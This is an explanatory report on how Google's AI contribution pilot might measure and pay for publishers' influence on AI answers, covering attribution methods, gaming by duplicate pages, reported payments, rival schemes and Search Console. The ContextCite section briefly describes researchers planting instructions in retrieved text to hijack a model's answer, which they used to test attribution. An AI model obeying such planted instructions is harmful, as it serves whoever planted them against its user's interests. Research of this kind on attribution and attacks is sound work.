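Those estimates assume that the company measures every query. It could measure a random sample and scale up the results, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan suggest, so cost alone doesn't rule out the Shapley value for Google. Sampling would work better for large sites than for small ones. If Google measured one answer in 1,000, a site that influenced 50 answers a month would usually appear to have influenced none.

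### Cheaper versions

The simplest shortcut is to give every retrieved page the same credit. Another is to weight pages by how closely they match the user's question. Ye and Yoganarasimhan compared both with the full Shapley calculation and found average errors of 158% for equal credit and 32% for weighting by relevance. That gap is probably misleading, because percentage errors become huge for reviews that deserved almost no credit. In points, the two shortcuts were off by about the same amount, 0.33 and 0.34, on reviews worth 1.08 on average.

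The paper's own method, Cluster Shapley, groups documents with similar embeddings, treats each group as one document, and splits the group's score equally among its members. In the three-page example, it could treat A and B as one document with a score of 60 and give them 30 each. The average error was 26% when the method used about 2% of the computation needed for the full calculation, and 12% when it used 60%.

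*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) also notes that exact Shapley values are feasible to compute only for small numbers of documents. It warns against calculations that treat documents as independent, because documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

MaxShapley measures each page's contribution without rewriting the answer. A model breaks the finished answer into key points and scores how well each page supports each point. MaxShapley then uses arithmetic to turn those scores into shares of credit. If one page supports a point with a score of 1 and another with a score of 0.4, they split the first 0.4 equally and the stronger page keeps the remaining 0.6, so the stronger page gets 0.8 and the weaker one gets 0.2.

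Patel and colleagues tested this method on about 100 questions from each of three collections, with six sources per question. It used less than 6% of the computation of the full Shapley calculation. They measured its accuracy by comparing its top-ranked sources with those people had marked as relevant, and it scored above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. It reproduced the full Shapley ranking less well on the messiest collection, which may be the most like the open web.

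MaxShapley has a different weakness for a scheme that pays for influence. It uses only the question, the sources and the finished answer, so it would also credit a page that merely matched what the model had already learned.

The method does avoid one source of noise. Patel and colleagues found that an AI grader gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers with the same meaning. In any method that rewrites and regrades whole answers, a change in wording could therefore alter the score and look like the influence of a page.

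### ContextCite's random removals

ContextCite tests for influence directly, but without trying every combination. It works like this:

1. Divide the retrieved text into pieces, usually sentences, although whole pages would also work.
2. Remove a random selection of them, with each piece having an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate how likely the model would be to write the original statement from what is left.
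4. Repeat this at least 32 times with different random selections.
5. Fit a linear model, which gives each piece a weight and predicts the result by adding up the weights of the pieces that stayed. Those weights are the scores.

A statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most of the weights to zero and therefore needs few runs. In one example with 98 sentences, ContextCite used 32 runs, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. Each run also takes fairly little compute, because the model scores existing text rather than writing new text.

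Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the original statement became. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, text similarity and two methods that use the model's internals. In another test, the researchers planted instructions in the text to hijack the model's answer, so they knew the true cause when the attack worked. In those cases, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential more than 95% of the time.

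Because ContextCite measures the probability of the original wording, it might credit a page that only changed how the model phrased something.

We can apply the same idea to the three-page example by fitting the linear model to the answer's points instead of its probability. When A is present, the answer always gets the 60 points that A and B share. When A is absent, B is present half the time, so the answer gets an average of 30 of those points. A's score is the difference, which is 30. B also gets 30, and C gets 40. These scores match the Shapley values, but they would no longer match if someone added another copy of A or B.

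### Gaming a measure with copies

If A's owner publishes a second copy of page A and Google retrieves both, the answer doesn't improve, so its value is still 100. Under the Shapley value, three identical pages now share the 60 points and get 20 each. A's owner has two of them, so the owner's total rises from 30 to 40, while B's falls from 30 to 20. With nine copies of A in all, the owner would get 54 of the 60 points.

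*A Marketplace for Data* describes the same trick with two sellers who each start with half the revenue. When one lists the same data twice, that seller's share rises to two-thirds. The paper proposes a test called robustness to replication: a seller's total payment for an item and all its copies should be at most slightly more than the payment for the item alone.

In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), two parties pooled their data to train a program to recognise digits, and one of them added up to four copies of its own data. With each copy, that party's combined Shapley value rose and the other party's fell.

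The methods respond differently to one extra copy of page A:

| Method | A, B and C before the copy | Total for A's owner after the copy | B after the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit per page | 33, 33, 33 | 50 | 25 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 30, 30, 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Random removals with a linear fit | 30, 30, 40 | 30 | 15 |

With random removals, the owner gains nothing by copying the page once, and a third copy would reduce the total to 22.5. This calculation gives the Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory that counts every group of pages equally. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) lists it, along with a modified Shapley value, among the rules that remove the reward for copying.

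The scores now add up to 85 instead of 100, so copying would pay again if Google divided a fixed sum for that answer in proportion to the scores. The owner would get 30/85, or about 35%. Copying wouldn't pay if Google set a fixed price per point.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan argue that the Shapley value discourages redundant content, since pages that repeat each other get low scores. This holds for each page, but not for an owner who controls several of them. Their argument that publishers would struggle to game a system whose workings are hidden is more persuasive, though the secrecy also disadvantages honest publishers.

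Google could also count publishers instead of pages, so that a second copy on the same site would add nothing. The owner could then put the copy on a different site.

Copying somebody else's page may be a bigger problem. If a stranger copies page C and Google retrieves both versions, the Shapley value gives the stranger 20 points and cuts C's score from 40 to 20. Random removals do the same. Leave-one-out gives the stranger nothing, but it also cuts C's score to zero. None of these methods can show who published the information first.

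### Overlap that the system never sees

In the example so far, Google retrieves every page with the relevant information. If it retrieved A and C but not B, A would get all 60 points under any of the removal methods, and B would get nothing.

This probably happens a lot in news. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) studied 1,974 search queries about the US-Iran war from a single hour in June 2026. They broke the retrieved articles into individual facts and comments and recorded which publishers had carried each one. When they looked only at the articles retrieved for a single query, 86% of the facts and comments cited in the answer seemed to come from only one publisher. That fell to 27% when they looked across all the articles in the study, where each item was carried by 22 publishers on average.

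A war that every newsroom is covering is close to the most extreme case of duplication, and questions about sourdough would presumably show much less. But the study only included articles that the search engine had retrieved for at least one of the queries, so the true overlap was probably greater than the study found.

Overlapping coverage can therefore reduce a page's earnings in two ways. The page shares the credit if Google also retrieves other pages on the same subject, and it gets none if Google retrieves only those other pages. A page on a subject that few others cover avoids both problems, which would fit the report that niche subjects earn more.

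Mobius and colleagues propose building an index in advance that lists every publisher of each fact and when they published it. A marketplace could then split the credit for a fact equally among its publishers, which is equivalent to a Shapley value calculated by publisher, or give it all to the first. In their data, established news organisations got 42% of the money under the equal split and 46% to 50% under the first-publisher rule. The range is wide partly because many pages record only a date, and the researchers had an exact time for just a third of the established publishers' pages.

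The payment rules gave nearly identical results when applied only to the articles retrieved for each query. So if Google measures influence only among the pages it retrieves, its choice of formula may matter less for news than its choice of pages.

Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which announced its own marketplace for publishers' content in February 2026, so they have some stake in the idea of a shared index. Their system also depends on the model to list the facts it used, and a model can cite a source it didn't rely on, as Wallat and colleagues found with ordinary citations.

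### From influence to a payment

A score of 30 points isn't an amount of money. To get from one to the other, Google would need roughly this calculation:

monthly earnings = price × the sum, over all answers, of (weight of the answer × the page's influence)

It would leave out any answer in which the page's influence fell below the threshold. Google may do this differently, but it has to settle the same questions.

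When pages overlap, one owner's copying can cause another to lose earnings if there is a minimum score for payment. Suppose the minimum is 25 points and Google uses the Shapley value. At first, A, B and C all qualify. After A's owner adds a copy of A, the three duplicates (A, its copy and B) have 20 points each, and none of them qualifies. Both owners then earn nothing from these pages, even though B's owner did nothing wrong.

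Google could give more weight to an answer that 10,000 people see than to one that ten people see. It could also weight answers by the advertising revenue they bring in, in which case a page about mortgages might earn far more than an equally influential page about bread. Davies and Guaglione report that payments depend more on value than on raw usage, but "value" could mean value to the answer, to the user or to Google's business.

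Google could set the price as a fixed amount per point or as a percentage of its revenue. For the second option, Ye and Yoganarasimhan give a formula in which a page gets β × r × its share of the total score, where r is the revenue from an answer and β is the fraction the company shares. If an answer brought in $0.10 and Google shared half, pages A, B and C would get 1.5, 1.5 and 2 cents. According to Ye and Yoganarasimhan, the AI search company ProRata shares revenue equally with its sources, although its scoring method is also secret.

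**The monthly sum.** To produce the figure in the earnings panel, Google could measure every answer or estimate the total from a sample.

| Step | What is known about the pilot | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Only the generation phase counts | The method |
| Threshold | The contribution must be significant | The minimum |
| Weight | Users must have been shown the answer | Whether views or revenue matter |
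| Price | Nothing | The rate, and whether it is fixed |
| Monthly sum | Participants see a monthly total | Whether Google measures every answer |

Some proposals don't measure influence. *Sovereign Context Protocol* (2026) would divide revenue according to how often an AI system accessed each creator's content and how much data it received. Creators could check their share against a log. But the system would also pay for pages that the model retrieved and ignored, such as the bread recipe in the sourdough example, and a long page of that kind would earn more than a short page that supplied the answer.

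A publisher can't infer its influence from its earnings because the price is unknown. A site that earns $50 in a month may have contributed little, or it may have shaped thousands of answers at a low rate.

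## How much has Google paid, and how does that compare with other deals?

The reported payments from the AI contribution pilot range from less than $1,000 over several months to more than $1 million a year. Google hasn't published any amounts, and the known figures all come from one article by The Information. They cover only some participants, so they don't show what a typical participant earns.

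### The reported payments

In passages that Schwartz quotes, The Information gives four separate figures:

| Participant | Reported payment | Rough yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| One publisher that joined early | More than $1 million a year | More than $1 million |
| One publisher that joined a few months before the article | About $50,000 to $60,000 so far | $100,000 to $240,000 |
| Some smaller sites | Less than $1,000 over several months | Less than $2,000 to $4,000 |
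| Several small to midsize blogs and websites | Less than 0.1% of advertising revenue | Depends on the site |

The yearly equivalents are rough because they treat "a few" and "several" months as anything from three to six. The last two rows may include some of the same sites.

The $1 million is an annual rate, and the publisher may not have received that much yet because the pilot was less than a year old at the time. At that rate, a publisher would have received $750,000 after nine months. We also don't know how The Information's sources calculated the rate. If they multiplied one good month by 12, it could be well above what the publisher will earn in a year.

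Several retellings changed these figures. Keys writes that at least one large publication "has earned" more than $1 million, and Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) describes a publisher earning that sum "over a year", which is longer than the pilot had existed. Keys also changes the one publisher with $50,000 to $60,000 into several "smaller publications", and less than $1,000 over several months into less than $1,000 a month. Under that monthly figure, a site could earn $900 a month, or $10,800 a year, which is far more than The Information's wording allows.

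The 0.1% figure has also changed as others repeated it. The Information reported it as an upper limit, but Abu-Fadel gives it as "roughly 0.1%" and, according to Rijo, Schwartz said in a video that it was an average for all participants. Rijo notes that if the top earner's $1 million were 0.1% of its advertising revenue, that revenue would be $1 billion. The Information says the $1 million is a larger share of the top earner's revenue than the $50,000 to $60,000 is of the newer participant's, so the 0.1% figure almost certainly doesn't apply to the top earner.

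### What 0.1% of advertising revenue amounts to

For a site with $2 million in yearly advertising revenue, 0.1% is $2,000 a year, or about $167 a month. The sites in question earn less than that share from the pilot. A 1% increase in advertising revenue would bring such a site $20,000, ten times the most it could expect from the pilot at this rate.

A blog with $50,000 in yearly advertising revenue would get less than $50 a year. It might wait a long time to reach a payment threshold, if its country has one.

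The same share looks no more attractive to a large publisher. USA Today Co., an American newspaper group, had $80.9 million in digital advertising revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down 3% from a year earlier, according to Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain*. A 0.1% share of that would be about $81,000 for the quarter. The 3% fall cost the company about $2.5 million that quarter, so even the pilot's top reported rate of about $1 million a year would replace only a small part of the loss. Nobody has reported that USA Today Co. is in the pilot, but the comparison helps explain why large publishers might hold out for more.

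A low percentage doesn't necessarily mean Google pays a low price for each contribution. A site that gets most of its visitors from social media could have high advertising revenue but little influence on Google's answers.

### Why there is no average or total

The Information's figures are compatible with very different programmes. In the invented examples below, 100 participants include one with more or less each kind of payment that The Information reported:

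| | Earn $1 million a year | Earn $150,000 | Earn $1,000 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 1 | 1 | 98 | About $1.2 million | About $12,500 |
| Programme B | 10 | 30 | 60 | About $14.6 million | About $146,000 |

The typical participant earns $1,000 in both programmes, but Google spends nearly 12 times as much on Programme B. An outsider couldn't tell from The Information's figures alone which programme was closer to the truth.

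Google was spending at least about $1.1 million a year by late September, counting only the two publishers with individual figures and assuming they kept earning at the same rate. The total could be much higher, since this leaves out about 98 participants. There is no known upper limit, and Google may not have a fixed budget for the pilot if it pays a set price for each contribution.

### Why payments change from month to month

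Participants told The Information that their payments rise and fall without explanation. Nobody has published a participant's monthly figures, so the size of the changes is unknown. Schwartz's example in the video was $500 one month, a few thousand dollars the next and then $10, but Rijo notes that these numbers were hypothetical.

The simplest explanation is that people ask different questions each month. A site about tax returns presumably influences many more answers in the weeks before a filing deadline than in the summer. A site can also lose influence because Google starts retrieving a rival's page or updates the model that writes the answers.

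Google could also be changing the payments. It calls the pilot a way to learn how best to reward content, so it may well be testing different prices or thresholds. If it divides a fixed budget, each new participant would reduce everyone else's share.

Some of the variation could be chance. Suppose a site influences 4,000 answers every month and Google measures a random one in 1,000. Google would find four of them on average, but in many months it would find as few as two or as many as six. The site's payment could triple from one month to the next even though its influence had not changed. For a site that influences four million answers, the same sampling would produce swings of only a few per cent. If payments to small sites were much more erratic than payments to large ones, that would hint that Google estimates from a sample.

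Participants could help explain a fall in payments by comparing their figures. If most of them were paid less in the same month, Google probably changed its method or price. If only the gaming sites were paid less, a drop in demand is the more likely cause.

Whatever the cause, these changes make the payments hard to plan around, and a publisher could hardly justify hiring a writer after one good month.

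### Why niche sites may earn more

Rijo, citing The Information's article, reports that sites about niche subjects with committed readerships, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. The finding is limited because it doesn't include amounts or the number of sites, and it isn't clear whether "more" means in total, per page or relative to the site's other income. A gaming site might earn more in total than a cookery blog simply because it is ten times bigger.

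If the pattern is real, one plausible reason is the lack of competing coverage that Abu-Fadel mentions, since most measures give a page less credit when other pages supply the same facts. But gaming as a whole has plenty of competing coverage, so this explanation works better for narrow questions that perhaps three sites have answered, such as how to beat an obscure boss in a game that came out last week.

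That example also suggests a second reason, which is that the model can't have learned about last week's game in training and has to rely on the pages Google retrieves. Neil Vogel, chief executive of the magazine publisher People Inc., made a related point about AI deals in general. He said moving from evergreen articles (ones that stay useful for years) to new information had made the company's content more valuable to AI companies, according to Press Gazette. His logic is sound, though he has an interest in saying this because he sells that content.

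A third possibility is demand. Fans may ask Google a great many detailed questions, which would give these sites more chances to contribute.

Advertising value seems a less likely reason. If Google paid more for answers that bring in more advertising money, we might expect the examples to be sites about insurance or mortgages. But the pilot may not include any such sites, so this is only weak evidence. Scarcity and newness look like the best explanations for now, and they would often occur together.

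### How other companies pay

AI companies and their intermediaries pay publishers for different things, which makes a direct comparison of amounts difficult. A publisher that does badly under one scheme could do well under another:

| Scheme | What earns money | Who sets the price | A publisher earns little if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI contribution pilot | Significant influence on an answer | Google | Google judges its influence to be small |
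| OpenAI's news deals | Access to content | The two sides negotiate | It agrees to a low fee |
| Microsoft's marketplace | Value to an AI product | Publishers set terms, but pricing is unsettled | AI products rarely need its content |
| Perplexity's Comet Plus | Visits, citations and actions by AI agents | Perplexity sets the split | Few people subscribe |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | Each page request | The site owner | Crawlers refuse to pay |

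### Flat fees

Google has avoided the large lump-sum deals that OpenAI has made with major news publishers, according to Davies and Guaglione. In Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*, Vogel calls People Inc.'s deal with OpenAI "all you can eat", and Press Gazette reports that People Inc.'s deal with Meta is the same kind. Deals for retrieved content still typically included upfront payment in April 2026, according to Axios' *Microsoft wants to build the infrastructure behind the AI internet* (2026).

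The two sides negotiate a fixed price. The AI company then risks paying for content it hardly uses, while the publisher risks getting nothing extra if the company uses its content heavily. At $1 million for a year's access, the AI company pays 10 cents per answer if it uses the publisher's articles in 10 million answers, and 1 cent if it uses them in 100 million.

In return, the publisher knows what it will earn throughout the deal. No participant in Google's pilot is known to have a guaranteed minimum.

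Few publishers get a deal like this. Publishers and AI companies have signed more than 50 agreements since 2023, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a July 2026 report from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Most are still negotiated individually. Google signed up roughly 100 publishers in less than a year by offering standard terms, though many of them earn less than a lawyer would charge to negotiate a deal.

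### Microsoft's marketplace

Microsoft runs the Publisher Content Marketplace, where companies that build AI products license publishers' content for grounding. According to Microsoft's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), publishers set the licensing and usage terms, earn money based on "delivered value" and get reports on how AI products have used their content. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, was the first buyer, and Yahoo was joining as another in February.

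People Inc. also has a deal with Microsoft, which Vogel describes as "a la carte" pay-per-use. The pricing was less settled than that label suggests. Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace* reports that Kolar, a vice president at Microsoft AI, was still experimenting with different pricing models. Asked whether publishers earned money per query or per token (a short piece of text), he said Microsoft was starting with "pay for demonstrated value".

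This is close to Google's idea of paying for contribution. Kolar's examples also fit the niche finding. The score of a match is available from many sources, so no single source is worth much. But someone making an important decision might need a source that nothing else can replace, and an AI company might pay a lot more for that.

Publishers have a say in Microsoft's terms, which is the clearest difference from Google's pilot. Microsoft negotiated with each publisher in its own pilot, although Kolar expected to replace this with a standard contract that publishers could sign with a click. Publishers who have already licensed content to an AI company can also deliver it through the marketplace at the agreed price. Microsoft plans to charge a technology fee but take no cut of the transactions, Axios reports. But it both runs the marketplace and buys from it, so it has some interest in low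 prices.

Publishers take the risk that nobody uses their content, and buyers risk an unpredictable bill. Kolar gave the buyers' risk as a reason to keep the pricing fairly simple and consistent.

### Shared revenue

Perplexity pays publishers from a pool of subscription money. In August 2025 it announced Comet Plus, a $5-a-month subscription connected to its web browser, Comet. Publishers would get 80% of the revenue and Perplexity would keep 20% for computing costs, according to Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025). Perplexity may have changed these terms since the announcement.

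In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, Perplexity said each publisher's share depends on three kinds of traffic: people's visits, citations in search answers, and actions by AI agents. The flour company in the sourdough example could therefore earn something from its link under Perplexity's scheme, while Google would pay it nothing.

Perplexity made $42.5 million available to publishers, Digiday reported. At $4 per subscriber per month, it would need about 885,000 subscribers for a full year to generate that much for publishers. A publisher with 1% of the counted traffic would get $425,000 at that level, or $24,000 if Perplexity had 50,000 subscribers.

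Publishers therefore carry most of the risk when a scheme like this depends on subscriptions. eMarketer's *Perplexity payment model offers publishers a cut for AI content usage* warns that they may get little if the subscriber base stays small, and people can already find similar features in Chrome and Edge for free. Even an established publisher that does everything right could earn almost nothing if Perplexity fails to sell browser subscriptions. Perplexity said it would also continue an older programme that shares advertising revenue.

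ProRata's equal split of revenue, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan described it in 2025, leaves its sources with much the same risk. But they know what fraction of the revenue they share, while Google hasn't disclosed the fraction it shares.

### Payment per crawl

Cloudflare lets a website charge AI companies each time their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) request a page. It launched this service, Pay Per Crawl, as a private test in July 2025. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) explains the procedure:

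1. The site owner sets one price per request for the whole site.
2. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies with the price.
3. The crawler can request the page again and agree to pay. It can also state the most it will pay in its first request, which saves a step.
4. Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the crawler's operator and passes the earnings to the site owner.

With Cloudflare, the site owner sets the price, which no participant in Google's pilot can do. But a crawler's operator can decline to pay, and if it has no billing arrangement with Cloudflare, charging its crawler has the same effect as blocking it.

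Weiss and colleagues point out that Google uses the same crawler to collect pages for search and AI, and they put Google's share of referral traffic at about 88%. A site that tried to charge Google for crawling its pages would risk disappearing from ordinary search results if Google declined to pay.

Crawls are also a poor measure of use. Suppose a site charges 1 cent per request. It earns 1 cent if an AI company fetches a page once and uses it in 10,000 answers, but 30 cents if the company fetches another page every day for 30 days and never uses it.

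Cloudflare now accepts this criticism. In July 2026, it announced that it was starting to turn Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use. In the announcement, *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy calls a crawl "a crude measure of value". Cloudflare's data suggests that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit.

Pay Per Use is so far a set of experiments. The AI company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its search results, and You.com lets AI agents buy individual pieces of premium content when they need them. Neither arrangement had public prices at the announcement, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

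Ceramic can pay for a page that appears in search results even if the page doesn't affect the answer. This is looser than PPC Land's description of the new approach as paying for content that helped answer a question. If Ceramic had retrieved the four pages in the sourdough example, the bread recipe could have earned as much as the blog.

The change also gives site owners less control over the price. They set the price themselves under Pay Per Crawl, but under Pay Per Use the AI companies bring their own payment models and site owners decide whether to join. In that respect, Cloudflare has moved closer to Google's approach.

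### Google's other programmes for publishers

Google already pays thousands of publications under other programmes, mostly for the right to display or receive their content. Erickson describes three of these programmes in the June post.

Under **Extended News Previews**, Google pays more than 5,500 European publications to display their press content in Search, including in its AI features. This programme comes closest to overlapping with the AI contribution pilot, because both can involve the same AI Overview. However, Extended News Previews pays for what Google shows from an article, while the pilot pays for the article's influence on the AI Overview's text. An article displayed beside an answer but not used to write it could in principle fall under Extended News Previews and earn nothing from the pilot.

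**News Showcase** covers more than 2,800 partners in 33 countries. Google pays participating publishers a fee to choose articles for it to feature in its news products.

The News AI pilot pays for broader content rights and special ways of delivering content to Google. Publishers also work with Google on experimental features, such as AI-written overviews of articles on their Google News pages.

The broader rights may be a large part of what Google is buying. They could include permission to train AI models on the articles, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, which summarises a June report by The Information based on an unnamed source. According to the same report, Google plans to end a programme that pays publishers an annual fee to feature their articles in Google News. The programme sounds like News Showcase. Publishers who refuse to join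 the News AI pilot would then eventually lose the fee.

PYMNTS's headline presents training as a firm condition, but its article says only that the rights "could" include it. If the rights do include training, a news publisher might be paid for it under the News AI pilot, whereas the AI contribution pilot doesn't appear to cover it.

Erickson gives no payment amounts for any of these programmes, so we can't tell whether a publication earns more from them than it would from the AI contribution pilot. Their membership numbers are also hard to add up, since one publication could be in several programmes.

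## What does Search Console show, and can a publisher check the payment?

A participant in the pilot can see how much it has earned each month, but not which pages earned the money or how Google calculated the amount. Search Console also has a report on how often a site's links appear in AI answers, which ordinary site owners can see too. A participant can't use this report to check a payment, because it counts links and Google pays for influence.

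### The earnings panel

Davies and Guaglione saw screenshots of the earnings panel, which they say shows the programme's name, a monthly figure and some history. According to the help document that Schwartz quotes, participants can also check the status of transfers to their bank account. The terms, payment details and cancellation option are in the Search Console settings.

The payment a participant receives may differ from the panel's "estimated earnings" because of tax deductions and local payment thresholds, which are the minimum balances a participant must reach before Google pays.

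In an invented example, a blog earns $80 in May and $50 in June, in a country with a $100 payment threshold and a 10% tax deduction. Google sends nothing for May. If it carries the balance over, the blog has $130 after June and receives $117 after tax. The payment is correct, even though neither month's earnings match a bank transfer. Google's real thresholds for the pilot aren't public. Rijo points out that thresholds matter most to the sites that earn least.

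Davies and Guaglione found no detailed information in the panel about how Google calculates a payout. They also don't mention earnings for individual pages, the number of answers that qualified, or how much came from each of the three products.

Participants might have other screens that reporters haven't seen, but their complaints suggest they don't. Some told The Information that they have no idea how Google calculates the amounts, Rijo reports. Others told Ars Technica that tracking the money from month to month can be confusing, according to Abu-Fadel.

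Nobody appears to have reported a change to the panel between September and early December 2026. Google added a lot to Search Console on 1 December, but the additions were to its reports on visibility in AI answers.

### The generative AI performance report

Google launched the generative AI performance report on 3 June 2026 for a limited group of websites, beginning with some owners in the UK. It later opened the report to everyone, on 31 August according to *Search Console AI Report* (Satish M, 2026) or in September according to *Google Search Console To Add Click Data For Generative Al Features Report* (Schwartz, 2026).

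The report covers AI Overviews and AI Mode together. A second report covers AI features in Discover, Google's feed of articles on phones. At first the only measure was impressions, which site owners could break down by page, country, device and date. Practical Ecommerce's *Search Console's New AI Data Is a Start* notes that owners had no filter to separate AI Overviews from AI Mode.

Google counts an impression only when it shows a user a link to the site in an AI feature, according to its help page, *Generative AI performance report (Search)*. If the user has to do something to reveal the link, the impression counts only after they have done it, John Mueller of Google explained in June (Southern, 2026, *Google's Mueller Explains How AI Search Impressions Get Counted*). In an AI Overview, that means scrolling to the link or expanding the list that contains it, according to Search Engine Journal.

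In AI Mode, Google treats each follow-up question as a new query. Someone might ask why their sourdough starter smells, then how often to feed it, then whether rye flour would help. If Google shows a link to the same blog each time, the blog gets three impressions from one conversation.

Google also counts impressions differently in the report's chart and table. When an AI Overview links to two pages on one site, the chart adds one impression for the site, but the table adds one for each page. The table stops at 1,000 rows, so an owner with 40,000 articles can't list them all at once, although filtering by section should help.

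### What Google added in December

On 1 December, Google began showing clicks and click-through rates (clicks divided by impressions) for its AI features to sites worldwide. Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative Al Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, lists two more additions:

- Query groups sort users' searches into topics. A baking site might learn that it appears for questions about starters, without seeing the questions themselves.
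- AI impression share presumably shows how often a site appears compared with how often it could have, to judge by the name.

These two may have arrived later. On the same day, Southern (2026) wrote in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* that they were still coming.

Google said that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI search features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked several sites and found that most didn't. Both could easily be true, because Google's figure leaves half the sites without a higher rate, and Wilson-Beales says the sites checked weren't a fair sample. The counting rule also raises the AI features' click-through rate somewhat, because impressions leave out people who never open a list of links and so can't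 click a link.

Clicks help a participant judge whether its payment is worth much, but they don't help it check the amount, since the quoted rules don't make payment depend on clicks. If AI answers send a site 5,000 visits a month and each thousand visits brings in $20 of advertising, those visits earn it $100, which the participant can compare with the monthly figure in the earnings panel.

The two parts of Search Console now compare like this:

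| | Earnings panel | Generative AI performance report |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | Participants | Site owners generally |
| Products covered | AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| What Google counts | Significant influence on an answer | Links shown and clicks on them |
| Smallest unit known | One month's total | One page, or one hour |

Microsoft has shown AI citations in a similar report in Bing Webmaster Tools since February 2026, Wilson-Beales notes. Its measures include citations, cited pages and "grounded queries", according to Search Engine Roundtable. Grounded queries are presumably the searches that led the AI to a page, so a publisher would learn more about retrieval from them than from Google's query groups. But Microsoft's report counts citations and doesn't measure influence, so a similar report from Google wouldn't solve the participants'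 problem.

### A link without earnings, and earnings without a link

Rijo points out that a link in an AI Overview can register as an impression in Search Console and still earn nothing. Under the quoted rules, content should also be able to earn money without registering an impression, but this is an inference that no participant is known to have confirmed.

The pages from the sourdough example fill three of the four boxes:

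| | Google shows a link to the page | Google shows no link to the page |
|---|---|---|
| **The page significantly influenced the answer** | Earnings and an impression | Earnings but no impression (the baking blog) |
| **The page did not** | An impression but no earnings (the flour company) | Neither (the bread recipe and the university page) |

Even in the top-left box, the two counts can differ. If the link is in a list that the user never expands, the page could earn money from that answer without getting an impression.

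An AI Overview sometimes contains a Top Stories box, a row of news headlines. According to Wilson-Beales, Google doesn't say in its help pages whether links in that box count as AI impressions. If they do, a newspaper could collect a lot of impressions from headlines that had no effect on the text of the answer.

### Could a participant reconstruct a payment?

A participating publisher can't check its payment. To calculate it, the publisher would need to know how much its pages influenced each answer and what Google pays for that influence, and Search Console doesn't show either.

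Suppose the earnings panel shows $400 for March and $200 for April, and the performance report shows 200,000 impressions in both months. The participant can work out that it earned $2 per thousand impressions in March and $1 in April, but it can't tell why the figure fell. Google might have halved its price, or started adding more of the site's links after writing the answers. Or the site might have lost $200 of earnings from the Gemini app, which the performance report doesn't cover.

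More months of data would help a little. If earnings rose and fell with impressions for a year, the participant could reasonably use impressions to predict earnings. But the participant still wouldn't know whether the amounts were correct, because a method that consistently missed half of a site's contributions would produce the same pattern.

A participant could also check the payment by using Google-Extended to block grounding in the Gemini app for a month and seeing how far its earnings fell. This would be a crude test, since payments swing from month to month anyway and only a large fall would mean much. The block would also stop Google from training on the site, which could affect the result.

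A publisher could also check AI answers for information that only its page contains. If a gaming site is the only one to have worked out how to beat a new boss, and AI Mode gives people the same method, the site's guide very probably influenced the answer. The site could save screenshots of such answers and ask Google about any month in which it earned nothing, which might expose an obvious mistake. This check wouldn't show how many people saw the answer, and it wouldn't work for facts that appear on many sites or that the model learned in training.

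Participants could learn more by pooling their records. A hundred publishers with a year of monthly figures would have 1,200 data points, enough to see roughly whether some subjects earn more per impression than others. But Wilson-Beales notes that outside software can't yet fetch the AI impressions and clicks, so publishers have to export them by hand. The pilot's terms may also forbid participants from sharing their earnings.

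### The "black box" complaint

Davies and Guaglione quote a description of the pilot as "quite black box", which usually means that a system's inputs and outputs are visible but its workings are hidden. Participants see less than that, because they know what they published and what they were paid but not which answers Google counted.

Schwartz, who isn't a participant, made a similar complaint in a video that Rijo summarised, saying that Google should be "a little more transparent" about how it pays.

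Google doesn't appear to have given a public reason for keeping the payment method secret. In the December announcement, it did say that it couldn't show individual queries in the performance report for privacy reasons, because so many are unique. That makes sense, since a long question about somebody's symptoms or debts could identify the person who asked it. But privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold a page's total earnings, except perhaps when the page influenced only one or two answers.

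The other possible reasons are inferences. The most persuasive is that publishers would exploit a method they understood, for instance by publishing copies of their pages. Even without knowing the formula, a publisher that could see its earnings for each page could try several versions of an article and keep the one that earned the most.

This is a better reason for hiding the formula than for hiding everything. Google doesn't publish its full ranking formula for ordinary search either, and people constantly try to game those rankings, but it still shows site owners the impressions and clicks for each page. It could also show each page's earnings, perhaps after a month or two to slow down anyone trying to game the formula by trial and error.

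Google may also be withholding the method because the method keeps changing during the test and publishers might treat a published rate as a promise. This is a decent reason not to commit to a formula for next year, but Google could still tell participants what rate it used last month.

Google could also have commercial reasons for the secrecy. A detailed method might help competitors understand how its AI chooses and uses sources. A published price would give large publishers a starting point for negotiations. If publishers knew that Google paid 1 cent for a fully credited answer, a newspaper group could estimate how many answers it influences and ask for twice as much. There is no direct evidence that either concern explains the secrecy.

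### What an audit would need

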